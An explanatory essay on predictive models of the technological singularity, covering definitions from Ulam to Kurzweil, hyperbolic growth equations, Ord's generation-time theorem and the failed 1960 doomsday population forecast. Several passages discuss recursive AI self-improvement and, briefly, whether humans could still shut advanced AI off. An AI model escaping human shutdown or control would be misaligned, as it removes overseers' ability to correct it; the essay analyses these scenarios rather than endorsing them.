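# Predictive models of the technological singularity: their limits and the case for caution

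## What is a predictive model of the singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human affairs. In most accounts, this happens because AI systems become good enough to build better AI systems, so progress no longer depends on human researchers. A predictive model of the singularity tries to predict when that point will come, or how fast technology will change around that time, from a few measured quantities and an assumption about how they grow. These quantities might include world population, economic output, the computing power that a dollar buys, or the scores of AI systems on a test. People have been building such models since 1960.

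To judge a predictive model of the singularity, a reader has to know what it is supposed to predict. That is hard because writers have used "singularity" to mean quite different things.

### What the word means

The earliest known use of the term is in an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who had died in February 1957, about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long, gives no date or mechanism, and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

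The statistician I. J. Good (1965) introduced machines into the idea of the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

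The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the steps of the argument in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people could design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Chalmers says this holds only if nothing stops the machines from using their abilities (he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention) and if there is such a thing as intelligence that can be compared between systems.

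Even if those conditions hold, the argument shows only that each machine would be better than the last, not how much better or how soon. Gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving for ever, would be consistent with Good's reasoning, yet no machine would ever be even a quarter more intelligent than the first. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this, and whether they would is an empirical question that Good's argument does not settle.

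In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) focused on the difficulty of predicting the future. Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, reported that writers in his genre who extrapolated diligently were running into "an opaque wall across the future". He placed this wall at the point where technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, which Vinge did not consider a singularity.

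It might seem to follow that prediction is hopeless. I don't think the sceptic gets that for free

Vinge's claim is that we cannot predict what follows the arrival of superhuman intelligence. We can still estimate when it will arrive, much as one can know the date of an election without knowing the winner. Vinge himself named a range of years, largely from the trend in computer hardware. His claim does rule out models that extend a curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence to predict later values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), objected to such models. Extending Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) past smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge. It also contradicts Good, since progress should run faster once machines do the work.

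Past trends can also break down before the singularity. If AI speeds up research for some years before it surpasses human researchers, a date extrapolated from the earlier trend will be too late.

In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates in this period look nearly vertical but stay finite. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he later tied the word more closely to one event, the merging of human brains with AI, and stressed that he means it as a metaphor.

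The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. The kind relevant to forecasting is the finite-time singularity, where the solution of an equation goes to infinity at a definite date. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that this is a poor reason to reject the equation, because the equations of gravity also contain singularities, which merely mark where the theory stops applying. If the equation stops applying before the infinity, though, the date of the infinity in particular should not be taken literally.

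### A model of one is not a model of another

Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature. Besides those above, they include a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. He then noted which meanings each published model relates to.

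Predictive models of the singularity differ on what a singularity is. In one simple model, machine intelligence rises in a straight line past a fixed human level, producing superintelligence without any acceleration. Another group of models puts the singularity at the midpoint of a curve that is levelling off. When D. J. LePoire applied this idea to the history of physics, the midpoint fell in 1925. By that definition physics has already had its singularity, which is not what Good or Vinge had in mind. The economist Robin Hanson fitted world output over two million years with three successive modes of growth, for hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. If a singularity is a jump from one mode to the next, his model has several in the past.

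These definitions differ most importantly in what evidence bears on them. Fitting a curve to centuries of population or output data assumes that the singularity grows out of a process already under way. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense begins only when machines can do the designing, so Sandberg concludes that such historical fits can probably neither support nor refute it. The same is true of Vinge's wall. How well a model fits the past is therefore evidence about only some of the claims called "the singularity."

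The term is still used loosely. In July 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had declared that the singularity was here, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives making such claims had defined the term. He then tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology had not escaped human control, because people could still shut it off and mainly greed kept them from doing so. He said humans had clearly not merged with AI, and he did not think the future had become impossible to foresee. As for Good's machine, Marcus had earlier listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do no more than two.

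Some of these verdicts are more certain than others. Brains have clearly not merged with computers, but whether people "could still shut it off" depends on who would have to agree to do it. The complaint about definitions holds even if some of the verdicts are wrong. Two people can accept every fact about AI in 2026 and still disagree on whether the singularity has arrived, because one means Kurzweil's period of rapid change and the other means Good's machine.

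### Three shapes of growth

Most of the models use one of three curves, which are easiest to tell apart by how long each doubling takes.

In exponential growth the doubling time is constant. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no date is special. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. The owner of a lake goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and returns to find the whole lake covered, since seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold.

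In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Chalmers quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which AIs of human ability design their own processors. Their speed doubles after two years, then after one year, six months, three months, six weeks, and so on. These infinitely many intervals add up to four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite at a specific date, the end of the fourth year.

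Progress can accelerate, with each doubling faster than the last, without reaching a finite-time singularity. For example, if successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 and 2/5, with the nth doubling taking 2/n years, growth is super-exponential because it eventually overtakes every exponential. But the sum of these times grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity in a finite time.

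An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The standard case is the logistic curve. If it starts at 1 per cent of its ceiling with a doubling time of about 2 years, successive doublings take roughly 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.8 years. A seventh doubling is impossible because it would reach 128 per cent of the ceiling. The slowdown over the first four doublings adds only a few months, which an observer with rough data could easily miss. Kurzweil's lily pads also follow an S-curve, because they stop spreading when they have covered the lake.

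### What goes in and what comes out

Forecasters arrive at a date in three main ways. A curve-fit model takes a series of past measurements and a shape of curve, finds the version of the curve that passes closest to the data, and extends it. The forecast is the date at which the curve reaches some threshold, or infinity. The model does not include the causes of the growth. An extreme case in Sandberg's survey is Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which gives dates for fundamental changes in human thought. It rests on five data points, and its dates get closer together as they approach 2053. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the choice of the five points and the formula. Sandberg (2011) called the usefulness of such fits to data "debatable" in a later summary, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*.

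In a feedback model, current capability determines how fast capability improves. The modeller supplies a starting level, a rule for how capability affects progress, and numbers for the strength of that effect, and the model produces a growth path. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, built an early feedback model in 1985. He treated human and artificial computer scientists as one community, let money buy more artificial members, and assumed that the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more members, who lower the price further.

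Sandberg worked out some cases in which computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If spending at first adds the equivalent of the whole existing community each year, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over twenty-one. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore lengthens the time less than fivefold, because the feedback makes up for much of the missing money. But the model counts time from when machines reach near-human ability, so predicting a calendar date requires finding that starting point by other means.

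Feedback models also differ in which loops they include. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves only AI software, AI that also improves chip technology, and AI that also improves chip production. Delays are shortest for software, where each cycle requires training a new model, and longest for production, where each cycle requires building new factories.

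The remaining method is judgement, in which a person or panel weighs whatever seems relevant, including trends and models, and states a date or a probability. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Judgement can take account of factors that no equation includes, but an outsider cannot rerun it with one assumption changed to find out which assumption produced the answer.

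Sandberg defends simple models because they force their makers to state their assumptions, and an equation makes it easy to see how changing those assumptions changes the result. He thinks this may be worth more than the prediction itself. He also notes that nobody objects to population models for leaving out individual lives. But he concedes that technological progress might have enough freedom to depart from any simple model in unforeseeable ways. A population model counts people, who are much the same unit from one century to the next. It is less clear what a model of technology should count, or whether the past relationship between those counts will hold once machines do the inventing.

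## How does a simple equation produce a date?

Many of the dated forecasts come from one short equation or a close relative of it:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is capability, on whatever scale the modeller has chosen, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k scales that speed. The returns exponent r sets how strongly capability speeds its own growth. Each time A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r. With r = 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress, so A rises in a straight line. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. With r = 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast.

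There is no date in the equation itself. The date comes out of solving it, which takes a few lines of school calculus.

### Solving it

Begin by collecting everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−r) dA = k dt

In this form, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r), so equal gains come faster and faster as A rises. Now add up those small times from the starting level A₀, at time 0, to some later level A at time t. For any r other than 1, the sum is

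(A^(1−r) − A₀^(1−r)) / (1 − r) = kt

Rearranging this for A, when r is above 1, gives

A = 1 / [A₀^(1−r) − k(r − 1)t]^(1/(r−1))

Everything depends on the square bracket. It starts as a positive number and shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, the formula divides by zero and A is infinite. That happens at

t∗ = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

If A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, A initially grows at 10 per cent a year. It becomes infinite after 10 years if r = 2, after 20 years if r = 1.5, and after 100 years if r = 1.1. At r = 1 the formula for t∗ fails because the integral gives a logarithm instead of a power. A then follows the ordinary exponential e^(0.1t), which is finite on every date. A also stays finite on every date if r is below 1.

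Since kA₀^(r−1) is the growth rate at the start, t∗ equals 1 divided by the product of that growth rate and (r − 1). A forecaster therefore needs only two numbers, how fast capability is growing now and how far r lies above 1. Forecasters can try to read the growth rate off a chart, but r − 1 is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in r changes the date greatly. Suppose the growth rate is exactly 10 per cent a year and the best estimate of r is 1.1, give or take 0.1. The singularity is 50 years away if r is 1.2, and it never happens if r is 1.

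In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed the same sensitivity by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n. When A₀ and k both equal 1, the singularity falls at exactly t = n. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity moves later, but it disappears only when the exponent equals 1. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent as low as 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

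### Where an exponent above 1 comes from

A modeller need not put in an exponent above 1 by hand. It can emerge from two unremarkable relationships that feed each other. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote his model of a partly artificial community of computer scientists as a pair of equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the community, R is the yearly spending on artificial members, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and a is a constant. The top line is a shopping bill: money times what money buys. The bottom line is Moore's law, with one change, that the pace of improvement is proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. Neither line looks explosive. But together they make x rise with the square of c, and putting that back into the top line gives

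dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the square swamps everything else and the community grows as it would with r = 2.

Solomonoff then used estimates of hardware prices to attach a date to the equation. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion. Prices were halving about every four years, which would reduce the total to 100 million dollars by 2025. With spending of ten million a year, the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later, around 2036. He added afterwards that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of halving, a factor of 10 would delay the date by 13 years, though he also thought he had overestimated the hardware needed by at least as much. Software is a larger source of uncertainty,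 because the date assumes that someone has written the programs by the time the hardware is cheap enough, and Solomonoff allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for the theory behind them.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) derives an infinity in a similar way. It assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, V goes to infinity at a definite time.

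Moravec then questioned his own assumption, which he called "surely too optimistic". Discoveries often make earlier discoveries obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. So he weakened the link between knowledge and speed step by step to see when the singularity would disappear. It persisted until speed was merely proportional to knowledge (V = W), which gave exponential growth. V = W² still produced a singularity, and that relationship is plausible because it follows if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. In 1999 Moravec could not work out what happens between V = W and V = W². By 2003 he had the answer given above, that any power of W greater than 1 produces a singularity.

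*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives a more recent worked example. In the model, AI grows exponentially while people engineer it, because human intelligence stays fixed. Once AI matches human intelligence, it takes over the engineering, and the equation changes to dA/dt = kA². Kendiukhov used processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a rough proxy for AI and assumed that human intelligence was 100 times ahead. On those assumptions, AI catches up in about 10 years and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later, about 12 years from the start.

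He pointed out that the total is not very sensitive to the size of the human lead. If the lead is 1,000 times instead of 100, catching up takes just under five years longer. The exponent r matters much more. If the growth rate is the same just before and just after the handover, and r after the handover is 1.1 instead of 2, the last phase takes about 22 years instead of 2.2. Kendiukhov offered the calculation as an illustration, and conceded that the growth seen so far cannot show how growth will depend on intelligence after the handover, because for any candidate rule one can choose a k that matches the present trend.

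### How much hangs on the form

All of these models use a power of A or can be simplified to one. Economists like powers because they can describe slow, exponential or explosive growth by changing a single number, r. That is a good reason to start with a power, but it is not evidence that AI progress follows one.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asked which of the familiar results survive when the power gives way to an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). The sum of small times works just as before. A gain of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

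t∗ = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date. If the total is itself infinite, A never gets there. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. (f must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth would stall.)

Super-exponential growth asks for less. It requires only that the growth rate, f(A)/A, should eventually exceed any fixed level. For powers of A the two requirements coincide, since every r above 1 meets both, and a modeller who works only with powers will easily come to think that growth faster than exponential must have a date. It need not. Consider

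dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. The logarithm of any quantity rises at a speed equal to that quantity's growth rate, so log A rises at a speed equal to log A itself. This means that log A grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. A becomes extremely large very soon, but it remains finite on every date.

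The table compares five equations that start with the same level, A = 1, and the same growth rate, 10 per cent a year. The logarithmic one is a variant from Moravec that adds 1 to the logarithm, because log 1 is zero and A log A would therefore give no growth from A = 1.

| dA/dt | A after 5 years | A reaches 1,000 | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 A² | 2.00 | year 10.0 | year 10 |
| 0.1 A^1.5 | 1.78 | year 19.4 | year 20 |
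| 0.1 A(1 + log A) | 1.91 | year 20.7 | never |
| 0.1 A^1.1 | 1.67 | year 49.9 | year 100 |
| 0.1 A | 1.65 | year 69.1 | never |

An equation that produces a date does not necessarily grow faster than one that doesn't. The logarithmic equation has no singularity, yet it reaches a thousandfold gain only a little later than A^1.5 and almost thirty years before A^1.1. In year 50, A^1.1 has produced a gain of about 1,000, while the logarithmic equation has produced a number with 65 digits. A^1.1 catches up only in the last instant before its singularity in year 100. A small change to an equation can also create a date. Squaring the bracket (1 + log A), as Moravec also did, gives the logarithmic equation a singularity in year 10.

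Ord thinks the gap between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date is narrow, but the chance that real growth falls in it is not negligible. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A because there are more colleagues to learn from, total progress is proportional to A log A, which falls in the gap. Any extra friction, such as ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of it.

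Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had already argued for the A log A form, on much the same grounds, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil thought that the double exponential was already visible in long-run data. Although he did most to popularise the word "singularity", he preferred an equation without one, partly because he thought infinite knowledge could hardly come from a finite world. But a finite world also rules out 65-digit numbers for most things one might count, and the logarithmic equation soon reaches those. Both forms must fail somewhere, so the finiteness of the world does not favour one over the other in the range where either might hold.

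Ord also argues that no stretch of data can settle whether a process meets the blow-up condition, because the condition concerns the whole climb to infinity. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reaches infinity, even though the first three months look like the run-up to a singularity.

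*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability I always grows at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, the formula for t∗ gives the latest possible date of the infinity, even when growth does not follow an exact power. The paper also proposes controls, such as caps on electrical power, that would make the integral infinite and so rule out a singularity. The mathematics is sound, but an infinite integral alone would be poor evidence of safety, because it does not cap capability. The logarithmic equation in the table, for example, passes this test. The paper also describes controls that hold capability below a chosen level, which would give real protection if anyone could enforce them.

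### Steps and delays

In the equation so far, each tiny gain in capability instantly speeds up the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help develop its successor, and new chips take even longer.

Often the delay makes no difference. Ord compares it with the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough. But the delay matters when the steps last months or years and the forecast spans only a decade or two.

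Take the equation with r = 2 again, and let capability feed back once a year instead of continuously. The rule is now

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + 0.1 Aₙ²

Starting from 1, the first values are 1.1, 1.22 and 1.37. In year 10, when the smooth version reaches infinity, A is 6.1. It is about 400 in year 14 and about 16,000 in year 15. This is still an explosion by any ordinary standard, but it cannot have a singularity. By any given date the loop has run only a finite number of times, and each pass has added a finite amount, so A is still finite. The same would be true if the square were replaced with something far steeper.

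One might object that research does not really advance in annual jumps, since thousands of small improvements arrive all the time. The objection fails, because the delay matters here and the jumpiness does not. Ord also considers a smooth equation in which the speed of progress depends on capability as it was T years ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

A fixed delay of T years, however short, keeps A finite on every date. During the first T years, progress depends only on levels that A reached before the start, so A is still finite when they end. The same reasoning applies to each later period of T years.

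The remaining way to reach infinity is for the loop itself to speed up. Ord calls the time that one pass takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Write Tₙ for the duration of the nth pass and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

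Infinitely many passes must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. Ord calls the time requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose arrow must cover half the remaining distance, then half of what is left, and so on.

The gains do not have to grow from one pass to the next, and can even shrink, as long as they do not shrink too quickly. The requirement on time is stricter, because the passes must shorten fast enough for their total to be finite. If the nth pass takes 1/n of a year, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity is possible.

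Ord gives one of these schedules large gains and the other small ones. On the 1/n schedule, each pass multiplies A by 2^A. On the 1/n^1.01 schedule, the nth pass adds only 1/n. According to the theorem, only the second process has a singularity. If both start at A = 1, each has made four passes after a little over two years. By then the second process has reached 3.1, while the first has reached a number 620 digits long. The theorem correctly identifies which processes ever reach infinity, but it can't be used to judge which ones are worth worrying about.

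The theorem also explains why doubling times, which forecasts usually use, can mislead. Suppose every pass takes exactly one year, and A doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and rises sixteenfold in the third. The doubling time falls from a year to six months to three, and would approach zero if the pattern continued. There would still be no singularity, because the generation time stays at one year, even though the growth would look like the approach of one on a chart.

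### A floor under the generation time

Ord reduces Solomonoff's model to the series in Yudkowsky's example of AIs that design their own processors. Speed doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in half a year and so on, and these times add up to 4 years. Each doubling is one pass round the loop, so both halves of the theorem hold, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to turn a design into chips, no matter how clever the designer is. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, for a total of 3.75 years. Without the limit, the fifth would take an eighth of a year, but now it takes a quarter and ends at year 4. The five doublings make a 32-fold gain by then, whereas the equation without the limit gives an infinite one.

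The gain depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of three months, the gain is 512-fold by year 5. With a floor of one year, it is 8-fold at year 4 and 16-fold at year 5. With a floor of one month, it is only 64-fold at year 4, but more than 260,000-fold a year later. In every case growth becomes an ordinary exponential once the passes stop getting shorter, and a lower floor makes that exponential steeper. Ord expects AI to follow a similar course, with growth at human speed, then a super-exponential stretch while automation shortens the loop, then a much faster exponential, and finally a levelling-off. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

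Ord does not prove that there is a floor on how long a loop takes, but argues for one from the variety of loops. Replacing the most advanced technique for printing chips takes decades, redesigning a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software tools around a finished model can take seconds. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of the whole, so they should soon run out of things to improve unless the slower ones also continue. This is plausible, and any floor above zero, even a microsecond, is enough for the argument against infinity. But a floor of a microsecond would be of no practical comfort. To say anything useful about the coming decades, a sceptic has to defend a floor of months, which is a claim about factories and training runs that the theorem does not establish.

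### Does the singularity vanish when time comes in steps?

Physicists have reached a similar conclusion from general models of innovation. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) start from the idea that new things are combinations of old ones. M existing elements can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so if a fixed share of these works out, the number of new elements at each step grows exponentially with M. M goes to infinity at a definite date when they treat time as continuous, but remains finite, though enormous, when they keep the steps discrete. They conclude that the singularity comes from the continuous approximation and that real systems, being discrete, do not have one.

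In a worked example, Bellina and colleagues fitted the continuous model to 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, and got a singularity around 2058, give or take about 18 years. They then ran a discrete version, which predicts one milestone at a time. It put the next milestone in 2045 and the one after that in 2065, after the predicted singularity. They call the 2065 prediction purely speculative, but say it illustrates that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

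But the steps in this version vary in length. Each one lasts as long as the wait for the next milestone, and each wait is about two thirds of the one before (30 years, then 20, then 13). Waits that shrink this way have a finite total, so if the pattern continues indefinitely, infinitely many milestones occur before about 2103. That is a singularity by Ord's theorem, 45 years later than the continuous one. The conclusion of Bellina and colleagues holds for their equations with steps of fixed length.

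*Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives a similar example, in which a population starts growing at 2 per cent a year and the growth rate doubles each time the population does. The doublings take 34.65 years, 17.33, 8.66 and so on, so the population becomes infinite after 69.3 years. If the growth rate rose smoothly with the population, the equation with r = 2 would apply and the population would become infinite after 50 years. Growing in steps therefore postpones the date without removing it, provided the steps shorten fast enough. If the steps have a minimum length, or shorten as slowly as on the 1/n schedule, there is no such date.

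### What the modellers claim

Most people who build these models would not be troubled by the easy objection that growth cannot become infinite. Solomonoff, Kendiukhov and Ord all accept that their equations would fail before that point. They claim that the curve may fit well over a limited range, better than an equally simple exponential, and that this range may include everything that matters. A hyperbola that holds for only a few years can still cover a rise of many orders of magnitude, because so much of its growth comes at the end.

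This is a fair defence, and anyone who uses an exponential curve needs it just as much. Biologists use exponential curves even though no animal population grows exponentially for ever.

The defence does change which date a forecaster can quote. If the equation holds only up to a thousandfold gain, the forecast is the date of that gain, and the date of the infinity is at best an approximation. The approximation is excellent when feedback is strong. With r = 2 in the table, the two dates are less than a week apart. But it is useless when feedback is weak. With r = 1.1, the thousandfold gain comes in year 50 and the infinity in year 100, so a forecast of year 100 includes 50 years in which the equation is no longer assumed to hold.

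Sornette and Cauwels defend the date itself. In their study of markets, they find the model's breakdown useful because a price cannot stay on a hyperbolic path past the critical date, so something must change at or shortly before it. They point to a warning, first published in June 2005, that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006, which it did. This was a real success for the method, but we cannot judge from one success how often such warnings fail. Researchers can also test the method on many market bubbles, whereas there are no earlier intelligence explosions to test it on. And because the method predicts only that growth will change, it would be equally correct if a technology levelled off or transformed the world.

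A forecast that stops short of infinity can still depend on the equations holding almost until they reach it. "Though infinity is a bit high", Solomonoff wrote, a community of computer scientists at least 100 times as large seemed very likely within the 11 years. In his equations, with the spending he assumed, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before the infinity. By then the price of computing is halving every two weeks, so each new generation of hardware would have to arrive within days of the last.

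## What became of dates drawn from long-run history?

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The day has now passed, so this is one of the few forecasts of its kind that anyone can check against the outcome.

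### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suspected that people are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions against hunger, disease and weather, and a bigger coalition may do this better, so the growth rate might rise with the number of people, N. They wrote the growth rate as a power of N, which gives

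dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the equation of the previous section with a returns exponent of r = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of the infinity. To find the constants, they searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, discarded those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50. So r was about 2.01, and the typical gap between the curve and the estimates was only 7 per cent.

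On such a curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke. The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The New York Times reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the middle of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). That day was also his birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the curve backwards for fun, reaching a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

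### The letters

The criticisms in *Doomsday*, by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), and the authors' reply together took up eleven pages of *Science* in March 1961. According to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the original work ridiculous and plainly absurd, but the authors stood by both the mathematics and the conclusion.

It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant all this. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician, and that he never wrote about human population again after the controversy. Von Foerster himself misread a deadpan letter that *Science* sent him. He took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned just before publication that it was a joke and hurriedly revised his answer.

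One objection from demographers was that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. That is true, and it rules out the infinite population the curve predicts at doomsday. But the curve's doubling time drops below nine months only about a year and a half before doomsday, when the population would already be around 120 billion. Someone who accepted the objection could still have expected 25 billion people by 2020.

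The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It took about thirty years to show that the forecast was unreliable.

### Where the curve and the world parted

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which world population reached each billion up to six, and Son Mühür's *Dünya nüfusu ne kadar oldu?* gives 2010 and 2022 for seven and eight. The last column below is interpolated between those years, and the middle column comes from the 1960 formula.

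| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the curve was below the real population. In 1974 the gap was 12 per cent, larger than the original fit's 7 per cent but still respectable for a formula with three constants. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. The curve overtook the real population about halfway to the predicted doomsday. MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, has the real population still above the curve in 1994, but these estimates are too rough for a one-year difference to matter.

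Population growth had already fallen below the predicted rate by the 1980s. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, against 1.7 on the curve. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7 per cent a year when the curve predicted 2.2, and in the following twelve years by 1.5 when the curve predicted 3.0. The earlier lead hid this shortfall, so for about fifteen years after growth fell below the predicted rate, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the formula was still accurate.

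By 2026 the curve was useless. Interia's *Data końca świata 2026* (2026) puts the world's population that autumn at about 8.3 billion, a level the curve had reached in 2004. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports a slightly lower US Census Bureau estimate of 8.2 billion for July.

The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error, which runs to the spring of 2032 and so has not strictly expired. Moving the date of infinite population to the end of that margin, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 33 billion people in November 2026.

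### Births and deaths

A population grows at its birth rate minus its death rate (leaving aside emigration into space, which the 1960 paper considered). By the mid-twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and better food had cut death rates in much of the world, while birth rates stayed high. This sped up growth, but it could happen only once, because death rates cannot fall below zero.

The paper estimated that halving the birth rate would balance births and deaths, which is enough to work out how soon this limit would apply. If so, deaths were offsetting about half of births, and the growth rate was about half the birth rate. Eliminating death entirely would therefore only have doubled the growth rate. On the curve, the growth rate doubles when the time left has halved, which happens in about 1993. After that, even if nobody died, the birth rate would have needed to be higher than in 1960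 and to keep rising without limit.

Instead, people had fewer children. Population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year, in 1970 by Johansen and Sornette's figures and some years earlier by other accounts. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

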